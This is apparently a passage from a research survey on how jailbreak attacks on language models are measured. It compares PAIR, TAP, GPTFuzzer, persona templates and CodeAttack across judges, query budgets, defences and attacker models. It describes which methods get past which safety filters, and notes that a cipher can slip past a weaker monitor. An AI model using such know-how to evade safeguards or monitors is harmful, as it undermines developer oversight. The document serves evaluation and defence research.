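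Researchers can reduce the risk of an attack being tuned to its judge by using one judge to guide the attack and another to measure the reported result. PAIR's 2024 experiments used Llama Guard for both. In Owiredu-Ashley's set-up, the attacker receives the target's replies but not the judges' scores, so it can't tailor its prompts to those scores, although the judges' verdict still ends the conversation.

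The result also depends on how many replies the reporting judge checks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the success rate of a single reply from that of the best of many. Suppose an attacker collects 50 replies from the cinema assistant. A scorer could choose the most promising one and send only that to the judge, and the attack would count as a failure if the scorer chose badly. Or the judge could check all 50 and report a success if any of them revealed the ending. The second method can never give a lower success rate on the same replies, and it gives the judge 50 chances to make a false positive.

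The single-reply rate also doesn't show how much an attacker gains by repeating requests, which depends on how evenly the successes are spread across them. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the target model's temperature, the average single-reply success rate stayed about the same except at the highest settings, but many more requests succeeded some of the time instead of always or never.

### A panel of five judges

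Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), uses separate judges during and after the attack. During the attack, a fast scorer rates replies and determines when to stop. Afterwards, five models from different vendors judge every reply the scorer flagged: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. A reply counts as a jailbreak only if at least four of them classify it as harmful.

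The share of flagged replies that survived varied widely. PAP, the third attack in the table, rewrites a request once using a persuasion technique and gets no feedback from the target.

| Target model | PAIR | TAP | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 15.5% | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| Fable 5 | 29.6% | 59.9% | 54.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | not run | 93.8% | 71.8% |

Based on the scorer's flags alone, PAIR would have had a success rate of about 49% on Opus 4.8, but the panel confirmed a rate of 7.7%. PAIR could send up to 96 prompts per request and TAP at most 24, so the scorer had more chances to make a false positive with PAIR. The number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, because PAP had only one attempt per request, and the panel confirmed its flagged replies about as often as TAP's on the two older models.

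The 93.8% isn't directly comparable with the other figures because the attacker model did the scoring itself in that campaign, and it may have flagged fewer doubtful replies. A strict scorer raises the survival rate but can also miss real jailbreaks, which the panel can't catch because it reviews only the replies the scorer flagged.

The panel replaced an earlier panel of three judges, one of which had confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged replies. Because that judge almost always voted yes, a majority usually needed only one of the other two. The new judges' rates are closer together, except for Gemini's. Four judges called between 58% and 67% of the flagged replies harmful, while Gemini called only 20% harmful. If Gemini votes no, all the other judges must vote yes for a reply to count as harmful.

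The result also depends on how many of the panel's votes an attack needs to count as successful. On the attacks tried on all three models, Opus 4.8's success rate falls from 10.4% if one vote is enough to 1.4% if the panel must be unanimous. Fable 5 is the most robust model at every threshold. Opus 4.8 is the weakest if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 is the weakest if three or more are required.

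Franco also read a sample of replies to Fable 5.1's persuasion prompts that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and most of these then fulfilled the request. The cinema assistant might say that it can't reveal the ending, then list "details to watch for" that include who dies in the last scene. The panel is right to count this as a jailbreak, but a judge that looks for refusal phrases or reads only the first lines would miss it.

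Nobody has checked the panel's decisions against human labels on a large scale. Using judges from five vendors makes it less likely that a weakness in one company's model will determine the result, but judges can make the same mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels.

### Is the answer any use?

A model can comply and still give a useless answer. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. They found that the replies were mostly empty or incoherent.

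"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested whether jailbreaks make models less capable. One test sent jailbreak prompts to Dolphin, a model without safety training, so that any change in its answers would reflect ability rather than willingness. The other applied the same techniques to harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both tests, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. PAIR was one of the exceptions, and its StrongREJECT score placed it among the most effective of 37 attacks, perhaps because its prompts are in ordinary language and don't require the target to decode anything.

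*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) checked how many apparent successes would help someone cause harm. A group of five small attacker models sent 225 prompts each to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, covering three harmful tasks. A language model judged whether the target had complied. One researcher then read every reply the judge had accepted and counted only those with specific steps someone could carry out.

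| Target model | Nominal success, by the judge | Effective harm, by the human reader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 0% |

The Claude responses that the judge counted as successful attacks were harmless reinterpretations of the request, educational answers with caveats, or refusals. The judge often credited refusals for following the format the prompt requested.

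Claude's rate of zero depends on the judgement of one person, who read each reply once and kept no record of the individual decisions. Riegler and colleagues therefore had three automated judges apply the StrongREJECT rubric to the same replies. The judges rated between 2% and 12% of Claude's replies as harmful. For GPT-4o, the two judges that scored every reply rated 43% to 44% as harmful, while the third refused to score 41 replies and rated 14% of the rest as harmful. Claude's true rate may therefore not be zero, but all three judges put it well below GPT-4o's.

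The original judges overstated the success rate by 15 points for GPT-4o and 40 points for Claude. Part of this difference may come from the judges, since each model judged the other's replies. Even a single judge could make more mistakes on one model's style of refusal than on another's. If so, applying the same correction to both models would still give a misleading comparison.

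## Do iterative attacks or templates find more for the same effort?

In recent tests with equal query budgets, templates that disguise the request as a different task, such as completing a computer program, beat PAIR and TAP, but the persona templates that people shared in 2023 did not. The published success rates of PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer can't be used to compare results for the same effort, because PAIR and TAP search again for every request, while a template search runs only once.

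### When a template search pays for itself

Suppose a template search costs $F$ queries and the finished templates need at most $k$ queries per request, while an iterative attack needs $m$. The template search becomes cheaper when the number of requests exceeds

$$n = \frac{F}{m-k}$$

GPTFuzzer's search on Llama-2 used 50,000 queries, and trying its five best templates on a new request takes at most five more. PAIR uses up to 90 queries per request. At that maximum, PAIR takes at least 85 more queries per request than the templates, so the template search uses fewer queries overall after about 590 requests (50,000/85). PAIR therefore suits someone with only a few requests, while a template search is better for thousands.

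PAIR often stops well before its query limit. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allowed it 100 queries per request on five models, and it used 47.8 on average. At that rate, the template search takes fewer total queries than PAIR only after about 1,170 requests. PAIR failed on 39% of requests, and these took 82% of its queries, while its successful searches averaged about 14. An attacker who gave up sooner would therefore save most of the queries and probably lose few jailbreaks.

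A more efficient template search shifts the comparison in favor of templates. TurboFuzzLLM's search takes 4,000 queries, but after about 47 requests, its total query count is no higher than PAIR's would be at its maximum number of queries per request.

These figures compare only effort, and the attacks don't find equally many jailbreaks. On Llama-2, GPTFuzzer's five best templates worked on 87% of questions and PAIR on 4%. At those rates, an attacker with 1,000 requests would need at most 63 queries per jailbreak with the templates, including the queries used to find them, and about 2,200 with PAIR. The two rates come from different questions and judges, and GPTFuzzer's was measured on the same questions it used in its search, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

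The templates also have to keep working, because if the developer blocks them after 200 requests, the attacker has to search again. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 every two weeks from January to August 2024. An update in February largely stopped the human-written templates, while GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP stayed fairly stable. That doesn't show that GPTFuzzer's old templates still worked, because GPTFuzzer can search for new ones.

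Prompts from iterative attacks can also be reused on other models. Chu and colleagues took prompts built on Vicuna and tried them on eight other models. TAP's worked 54% of the time, GPTFuzzer's 41% and PAIR's 40%. The questions also worked 40% of the time without any attack, so only TAP's prompts were clearly worth reusing.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as needing no computation, which leaves out the work of creating it. The paper also argues that such templates have limited value because developers are likely to patch them.

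Showing that a template works reliably takes more effort than finding one that works once. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on a set share of requests in one subject area. Its "smart" attacker tries each candidate on a small sample and fully tests only the promising ones, while its "blind" attacker fully tests them all. GPTFuzzer's 50,000-query search was closer to the blind approach, since it tried about 500 templates on all 100 questions.

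### Tests under one protocol

In 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench gave researchers common sets of requests and common judges. He et al. note that using the same requests and judges doesn't equalise the attacks' resources, and that many later evaluations kept each attack's original search settings.

Chu and colleagues came closer to equal conditions. They ran 17 attacks on nine models, with 160 questions covering 16 kinds of prohibited use. Attacks that revise their prompts were limited to 50 changes per question, except for two gradient-based attacks. GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 640. AIM and Developer Mode v2 in the table are popular persona templates from JailbreakChat.

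| Attack | Average, nine models | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 64% | 41% | 80% | 92% |
| TAP | 65% | 43% | 71% | 76% |
| GPTFuzzer | 58% | 25% | 41% | 79% |
| AIM | 62% | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Developer Mode v2 | 43% | 0% | 51% | 52% |
| Plain question | 42% | 39% | 38% | 49% |

On average, a single fixed template, AIM, did almost as well as PAIR and TAP and better than GPTFuzzer. But AIM was near-perfect on some models and failed completely on others, while the success rates of PAIR and TAP never fell below 40% on any model. TAP matched PAIR with a limit of 34 prompts, compared with 50 for PAIR.

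These averages are hard to interpret because the models already answer some of the questions when asked plainly. On Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR's average success rate was only two points higher than that of the plain questions, because it helped a lot on some questions and hurt on others. For illegal activities, the plain questions never worked, while PAIR succeeded 50% of the time, TAP 17% and GPTFuzzer 7%. For questions about hiding the use of AI, the plain version always worked and PAIR succeeded only 73% of the time. A test of jailbreaks would be more informative if it left out questions the model already answers, since an attack can't improve on them and an elaborate prompt may provoke a refusal.

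Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, use a different check. They group similar attacks, give every attack in a group the same number of queries, and repeat the plain request the same number of times for comparison. An attack with several variants gets fewer repeats of each. A request counts as broken if any attempt succeeds:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{@\text{max\_q}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\max_{n,v}\, I(Q_{d,n,v})$$

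Here $D$ is the set of requests, $Q_{d,n,v}$ is the $n$-th attempt at request $d$ with variant $v$, and $I$ is 1 if the judge finds a jailbreak. The experiment used the 100 requests of JBB-Behaviors, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge. The targets ran at temperature one so that repeated attempts could get different replies. PAIR was not among the 19 attacks.

| Attack | Queries | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average |
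|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 80 | 75% | 34% | 33% | 78% | 36% | 17% | 45.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | 80 | 73% | 39% | 79% | 69% | 34% | 1% | 49.2% |
| Plain request | 80 | 98% | 9% | 27% | 67% | 11% | 9% | 36.8% |
| CodeAttack | 36 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 24% | 86.7% |
| Developer Mode | 5 | 99% | 9% | 59% | 64% | 0% | 0% | 38.5% |
| DAN | 5 | 95% | 8% | 57% | 33% | 0% | 1% | 32.3% |
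| AIM | 5 | 100% | 5% | 33% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 23.3% |
| Plain request | 5 | 58% | 4% | 16% | 46% | 7% | 5% | 22.7% |

GPTFuzzer's lead over TAP depends on one target, Llama-3.1-8B. TAP did better on four of the six targets and would lead by 48% to 43% if Llama-3.1-8B were excluded.

TAP and GPTFuzzer both did worse on Vicuna than sending the undisguised request 80 times. Perhaps their rewrites stopped asking for the same thing, or their own judges ended some searches by accepting replies that the HarmBench classifier then rejected. On Claude Sonnet 4, GPTFuzzer again did worse than repeating the request, but TAP did better.

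The persona templates almost never worked on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and did worse than the plain request. Templates can also stop working quickly. On GPT-3.5, AIM worked on 99% of questions in the tests by Chu and colleagues but on 2% in Luo and Han's. Luo and Han used the version of GPT-3.5 from OpenAI's February 2024 update, which may account for much of the drop.

CodeAttack, which presents the request as a code-completion task, is also a set of fixed templates. It did far better than TAP or GPTFuzzer with fewer than half the queries. Against the cinema assistant, such a template would turn the question about the ending into a programming exercise. CodeAttack's success suggests that a template's effectiveness depends on how it changes the request, and that fixed text isn't in itself a weakness.

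He and colleagues found the same pattern in a comparison that included PAIR. They ran 11 attacks on the 200 standard HarmBench requests, with Llama Guard 4 as the judge. Each attack could send up to 100 queries, and those with fixed templates used each template once. The averages cover two Llama 3.1 models, two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and GPT-4o.

| Attack | Queries allowed | Success rate | Mean queries |
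|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 100 | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| TAP | 100 | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| GPTFuzzer | 100 | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| Best-of-N | 100 | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| ReNeLLM | 100 | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | 8 | 90.7% | – |
| CipherChat | 5 | 88.5% | – |
| DeepInception | 8 | 24.1% | – |

CodeAttack and CipherChat used at most eight queries and beat PAIR and TAP. DeepInception, which uses nested fictional scenes, did much worse, so a fixed template doesn't guarantee success. A lenient judge is less likely to explain CodeAttack's lead than Best-of-N's, because with CodeAttack the judge has at most eight chances to make a false positive. CodeAttack also did well in Luo and Han's tests, which used a different judge.

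Which attack succeeds most often depends on the query budget, so a study that reports only the final success rate can't show how attacks compare at smaller budgets. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five queries and Best-of-N on 43.5%, but after 100 queries Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. A single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of requests with one query, more than PAIR achieved in ten.

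ReNeLLM combines the two approaches by having an attacker model rewrite the request and then place it inside a ready-made scenario. It needs very few queries to the target, but it may call the attacker model many times before sending anything, because it first checks whether the rewritten prompt still has its harmful meaning. A study by He and colleagues found no attack driven by a language model that made the fewest calls to both the attacker and the target. They then built ReCode, which rewrites each request once and adds small random changes and a code-style template. It averaged 7.19 attacker calls per request on GPT-5.

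### What happens when defences are added

Chu and colleagues also tested the attacks against eight defences, separately and all together. Five were a perplexity filter, OpenAI's moderation service and the first three versions of Llama Guard. The other three were:

- Self-Reminder, which surrounds the question with instructions to answer responsibly.
- Erase-and-check, which deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains.
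- Prompt Guard, a much smaller classifier than Llama Guard, also from Meta, trained on a large collection of attacks.

The table gives average success rates for the most informative cases. LAA starts from a template and searches for a suffix, DrAttack splits a request into harmless-looking fragments, and AdvPrompter trains a model to write suffixes.

| Attack | No defence | Prompt Guard | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
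|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 64% | 56% | 64% | 33% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 59% | 65% | 38% | 19% |
| GPTFuzzer | 58% | 1% | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| AIM | 62% | 0% | 62% | 33% | 0% |
| LAA | 87% | 0% | 87% | 10% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 12% | 9% | 17% | 2% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 57% | 63% | 41% | 36% |
| AdvPrompter | 34% | 29% | 34% | 12% | 4% |

Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the attacks begin. GPTFuzzer and LAA start from existing jailbreak prompts, called seeds, so their prompts resemble one another and a classifier can learn to recognise them. PAIR and TAP write more varied and natural prompts. The results fit this explanation fairly well. The success rates of all four automated attacks that use seeds fell to zero against the full set of defences, and Prompt Guard alone was almost enough to stop them.

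But avoiding seeds isn't enough to get an attack past the defenses. GCG and AdvPrompter use none, and their success rates fell to 2% and 4%. GCG's suffixes look so strange that the perplexity filter catches most of them. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that varied prompts also have to look ordinary, and even that may not be enough against several filters at once.

Prompt Guard may catch these templates as much because it saw them in training as because they are similar. Meta trained it on known attacks, which may well have included popular JailbreakChat templates or close variants. If so, the result shows that a filter can recognise templates it has seen, and a new family of templates might get through until Meta retrained the classifier. Testing it on templates written after its release would separate the two explanations.

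The 16% and 19% that remained for PAIR and TAP may not all be real gains for the attacker either. Sixty of the 160 questions come from six categories in which the plain question usually worked without any defence. PAIR's 16% is about 26 questions, and all of them could come from those six categories. The published comparison doesn't include plain questions behind the same eight defences, so it doesn't show how much the attacks added.

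These success rates also don't measure how many ordinary requests eight defences would block. Luo and Han measured this for smaller combinations. A newer version of Prompt Guard together with WildGuard, another classifier, cut the success of five attacks by an average of 87%. The pair also blocked 1.2% of 250 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts on GPT-5.4-mini and lowered a general measure of answer quality by 6.3%. The five attacks didn't include TAP or GPTFuzzer, so the 87% doesn't measure how well the pair would stop either of them.

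### Why PAIR and TAP can change places

TAP beat PAIR in the original TAP paper and in tests by He and colleagues, while the two were nearly level in tests by Chu and colleagues. In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) found TAP ahead in one comparison and PAIR far ahead in another. Their benchmark has 630 questions about 76 types of crime, and a language model grades each reply from 1 (no useful help) to 5 (detailed harmful information). The results are average grades, not success rates.

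TAP scored higher than PAIR on all eight set-ups of Gemini and GPT models. On GPT-4o, for example, TAP averaged 4.5 and PAIR 4.2. On two small open models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR averaged close to 4.5. TAP was only moderately successful on Llama, and on Gemma it did barely better than the plain questions.

The number of queries can't explain PAIR's lead. Tseng and colleagues ran PAIR with five streams of five rounds, or 25 queries, while their TAP tree had a branching factor of 3, a width of 5 and a depth of 5, which allows up to 57 queries. The grader is also an unlikely cause. They had to replace Gemini 1.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash for the small models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash graded both attacks.

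TAP's own judge is a more plausible cause. In the original TAP experiments, a weak judge produced false positives that ended searches early. A small target may give more replies that look compliant but contain little substance. This would hurt TAP more than PAIR only if the two programs used different judges, or the same judge with different instructions. An overly strict off-topic check could also be the cause, if it deleted all three prompts in the first round and left TAP with nothing to develop.

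He and colleagues got 91.5% with TAP and 79.5% with PAIR on Llama-3.1-8B, so the model isn't inherently resistant to TAP. The reversal in *LJ-Bench* is therefore probably due more to how the attacks were set up than to any general advantage of PAIR on small models. Logging why each TAP search ended would be an easy way to find out.

### Counting computation instead of queries

A query count leaves out the computation used by the attacker model and the judge, and it treats a query to a tiny model the same as a query to a huge one. An alternative is to count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a model performs. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* uses FLOPs to compare four kinds of attack: optimisation, prompts that a model refines, repeated sampling and genetic algorithms. Prompting methods used computation more efficiently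 than optimisation. The prompting methods are much closer to PAIR and optimisation is much closer to GCG, so we can infer little from this result about how iterative attacks compare with templates.

The same analysis describes success as a saturating exponential function of the attacker's resources. A simple curve of this kind is

$$S(C) = A\left(1-e^{-C/s}\right)$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation, $A$ is the highest success rate the attack approaches, and $s$ sets how quickly it gets there. An attack with a small $s$ is better on a tight budget, and one with a large $A$ is better when the attacker can afford to continue.

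Repeating an attack without using feedback from earlier queries produces a curve of the same shape. If each query has an independent 3% chance of success, $A = 1$ and $s$ is about 33 queries. A good fit to this curve is therefore not evidence that an attack benefits from feedback.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compare PAIR directly with templates. Their template attack picks at random from eight techniques in the *Jailbroken* paper, including AIM, role-play and encoding the request. They estimate the cost of one step as

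$$c_{\text{template}} = 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J, \qquad c_{\text{PAIR}} = c_{\text{template}} + 2N_A L_A$$

where $N$ is a model's number of parameters and $L$ is the number of tokens it processes. The subscripts $M$, $J$ and $A$ stand for the target, judge and attacker, and $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the target's reply. PAIR costs more per step because an attacker model has to write the prompt.

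The experiment allowed ten queries on each of 200 HarmBench requests and was repeated ten times. The table shows the computation, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs), needed to succeed on half the requests, and the success rate after ten queries. The Tulu 3 versions are successive training stages of one 8-billion-parameter model.

| Target model | Templates: TFLOPs to 50% | PAIR: TFLOPs to 50% | GCG: TFLOPs to 50% | Templates: final rate | PAIR: final rate |
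|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base model | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 52.4 | never | never | 50% | 42% |
| Tulu 3, preference training | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 | 67% | 75% |
| Tulu 3, reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 | 94% | 97% |
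| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | never | 86% | 98% |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 | 83% | 75% |

Templates reached a 50% success rate with less computation than PAIR on all nine models. On the models where PAIR also reached 50%, it needed 1.2 to 2.8 times as much computation. But PAIR had the higher success rate after ten queries on three models, most clearly on Qwen3 4B. For an attacker who wants some jailbreaks with little computation, templates are the better starting point on these models, and PAIR may then be worth the extra computation for the requests that remain.

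The totals are hard to reconcile with the formulas. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per reply, so one verdict should take about 32 TFLOPs. On seven of the nine models, that is more than the total compute reported for reaching 50% with templates. If the totals leave out the judge, including it would narrow the relative gap in compute per step, because both attacks need a verdict at each step.

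The test also used an unusual version of PAIR, a single chain of up to ten steps in which the attacker received only the latest prompt, the reply and a yes-or-no verdict. PAIR normally uses many short streams, so the test may underestimate what it can do with ten queries.

Time is another measure of effort. In the experiments by Chu and colleagues, GPTFuzzer took an average of 338 minutes on the 160 questions, PAIR took 701 and TAP took 772. GPTFuzzer was probably faster partly because it uses a small local judge. The times also depended on traffic at the companies that supplied the other models, so they are only a rough guide.

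### The same attack in different hands

Three of these studies tested the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, with very different results:

| Study | Requests | Queries or steps allowed | Judge | PAIR | TAP | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 160, own set | 50 | GPT-4 Turbo | 41% | 43% | 25% |
| He and colleagues | 200, HarmBench | 100 | Llama Guard 4 | 79.5% | 91.5% | 78.5% |
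| Luo and Han | 100, JBB-Behaviors | 80 | HarmBench classifier | – | 33% | 79% |

TAP's success rate on the same target ranges from 33% to 91.5% across three studies. In the tests by He and colleagues, TAP had already reached 60.5% after five queries, so a bigger query budget isn't the main reason for the range. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the requests, the judge, the attacker model and the code. Each study used a different attacker model for TAP, either GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5-7B or Vicuna-13B.

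GPTFuzzer scored almost the same in two of the studies and far lower in the third. The studies differ in too many ways for us to say which difference matters most. But a new attack that scores 70% on this model would be far above TAP's score in one study and far below it in another.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) tries to remove some of this variation. Its premise is that jailbreak results depend on small choices about how to run the models, recognise refusals and judge replies, and that papers often describe an attack only as a short prompt or program. The system puts the code for running models and judging replies in a shared library, so each attack needs only the code specific to it. It tests all the reproduced attacks the same way.

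Sharing an attack's code can't establish which version of it is standard. The July 2024 version of PAIR uses 30 streams of three rounds. Chu and colleagues used 10 streams of five, Tseng and colleagues five streams of five, and Ehghaghi and colleagues a single chain of ten. All four are called PAIR, but their budgets range from 10 to 90 queries.

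## How much depends on the model that plays the attacker?

The choice of attacker model can matter more than the choice between PAIR and TAP. A language model carries out both procedures, and a more capable one usually does so better. Chao and colleagues tried a few attackers in PAIR, but a weak result could have meant that a model either was bad at the task or tended to refuse it. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by using attackers modified not to refuse.

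### More than 600 pairs of models

Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers were 22 open models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. The 29 targets included closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

They ran PAIR, TAP, the persuasion attack PAP and the multi-turn attack Crescendo. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and gradually leads the target towards the request, for example from the film's genre to its last scene. To save money, they didn't use PAP or Crescendo on the closed models.

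Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. The HarmBench classifier then checked every reply, and a request counted as broken if any reply was a jailbreak. The researchers measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law.

More capable models were better attackers. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. For PAIR alone, on a smaller set of model pairs, the correlation was 0.67. The correlation was similar (0.62) on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously dangerous requests, although every attacker succeeded more often there than on HarmBench.

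More capable targets were also harder to jailbreak. The best attacker scored 62% on the exam. The highest success rate against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached 62%, and quickly above it. With four early Llama models left out, a curve based on the target's score explained 83% of the variation in this success rate.

### The capability gap

To combine the two trends, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap between an attacker with exam score $a$ and a target with score $t$ as

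$$\delta = \mathrm{logit}(a) - \mathrm{logit}(t), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit stretches differences near the ends of the scale. A rise from 20% to 30% adds 0.54 to the logit, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5, because the second rise removes most of the remaining errors. An attacker that scores 62% and a target that scores 38% are about 1 logit apart.

They fitted a line for each target, using the most successful attack for each pair. The median line, leaving out the Llama-2 models and Llama-3-8B, is

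$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{success rate}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

With no gap, the right-hand side is −0.79, which corresponds to a success rate of about 31%. A gap of +1 gives 0.94, a success rate of about 72%, and a gap of −1 gives −2.52, a success rate of about 7%.

The table applies this formula to several attackers. The 41% target matches Llama-3.1-8B's exam score.

| Attacker model | Attacker's exam score | Predicted success, target scoring 41% | Predicted success, target scoring 80% |
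|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 25% | 11% | 0.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 39% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62% | 67% | 9% |
| A model scoring 80% | 80% | 90% | 31% |

By this estimate, Qwen2.5-72B would succeed on two thirds of requests against a target that Vicuna-13B rarely jailbreaks. A published success rate can therefore go out of date even if the target never changes, because anyone can repeat the attack with a newer attacker model.

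The choice of attacker may also explain much of the difference in results between the three studies that ran TAP on Llama-3.1-8B. The formula gives a 28-point difference between two of their attackers, Vicuna-13B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The predictions for highly capable targets are less certain. Every closed reasoning model in the study scored higher on the exam than every attacker, so the study never tested one against a stronger attacker. The researchers also gave open models the exam without letting them write out their reasoning, but took the closed models' scores from published results. If the closed models did reason during the exam, the gap between them and the attackers is smaller than it looks.

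Panfilov and colleagues also use the formula to forecast how well human testers will do. They represent a person as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8%. The formula predicts a 31% success rate against a target with the same score, and about 7% once targets reach 96%. The forecast assumes that exam scores measure people's jailbreaking skill as well as they measure models'. It also assumes that the four attacks represent what people do, although the researchers acknowledge that people can reuse a trick from one request on the next.

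### The judge, the procedure and the attacker's skills

In a separate experiment, the researchers ran PAIR with two fixed attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, and changed only the judge inside the loop. More capable judges were better at picking the most promising prompt, so the top-rated prompt succeeded more often. But the share of requests broken by at least one of the 25 prompts hardly changed.

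Better scores evidently didn't help the attacker write better prompts. This fits the other evidence that PAIR gains little from feedback, although a stronger attacker than these two might make more use of it.

TAP's sharp drop in success with GPT-3.5 as its judge doesn't contradict this, because a false positive ended the search in that test. Panfilov and colleagues let all 25 attempts run and scored them afterwards. A cheap judge model therefore seems good enough if it can't end the search.

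They also compared the four attacks at nearly equal budgets, with 24 attempts for Crescendo and 25 for the others. TAP did best overall, ahead of PAIR, and PAP did worst. This is better evidence for TAP's search method than the original comparison, in which TAP had the larger budget. *DACE* (2026) similarly says that when PAIR and TAP share an attacker and a judge, as in its own tests, the difference between their results shows what the tree adds.

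The ranking varied by target. Crescendo and PAP did better than the other two on some of the more robust models. Panfilov and colleagues attribute the strong results in Crescendo's original paper to the use of GPT-4 as the attacker.

An attacker's success correlated most strongly with its exam scores in social sciences, such as psychology, and less strongly with those in science and engineering. The researchers speculate that jailbreaking relies on persuasion and psychological insight. That is plausible, since many successful prompts use role-play or appeals to authority. But a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion, and models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them.

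### Old attackers in new papers

Researchers who run PAIR or TAP with the original attackers, Vicuna-13B or Mixtral, underestimate what the same procedure can do with a current model.

Newer papers often use attackers that are only a little stronger. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which introduces a trained attacker called TRACE, runs PAIR with Qwen2.5-7B and a limit of five queries. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (October 2026), which covers multi-turn attacks, uses two Mistral models from February 2024 as attackers.

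If every attack in a test uses the same outdated attacker model, the test can still show which procedure works best with that model, but not that the target is safe. Comparisons between attacks are also less informative when a new method comes with its own specially trained attacker and PAIR is given a small general-purpose one, because the new method's lead may come mostly from the attacker.

### Does capability protect the target?

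Panfilov and colleagues left Llama-3-8B and the three sizes of Llama-2 out of their curve for targets. All four models were much more robust than their exam scores predicted, even against far more capable attackers. Llama-2 is known for refusing too much, even some harmless requests, and Llama-3-8B seems to have been trained on attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

Safety training can therefore protect a weak model. It may also account for part of the general trend, because newer models tend to be more capable and have more safety training. The study can't separate these effects, since developers rarely disclose how much effort they put into safety.

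The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a much weaker link, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). AISI's Xander Davies (2025) presented the same data in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He said that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but the large improvements came from targeted investment, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges.

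AISI adds that a target model's capability can even help an attacker, because the model may understand a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read. For example, a customer could ask the cinema assistant about the ending, using a cipher that the program checking its replies doesn't recognise.

The 0.097 comes from a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents, which are models that can use tools, to break their rules. The organisers selected 4,700 attacks and tested them on 19 models. AISI's experts also develop universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, but the figure doesn't come from that work.

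The two studies measure quite different things:

| | Capability-gap study | Competition data |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 29 chat models, from very small to frontier | Frontier models acting as agents |
| Attacks | New prompts written for each target | Human-written attacks, reused across models |
| Robustness | Highest success rate of any attacker | Average success rate of the attacks |
| Capability | MMLU-Pro | GPQA, a test of difficult science questions |
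| $R^2$ | 0.83, without four outliers | 0.097 |

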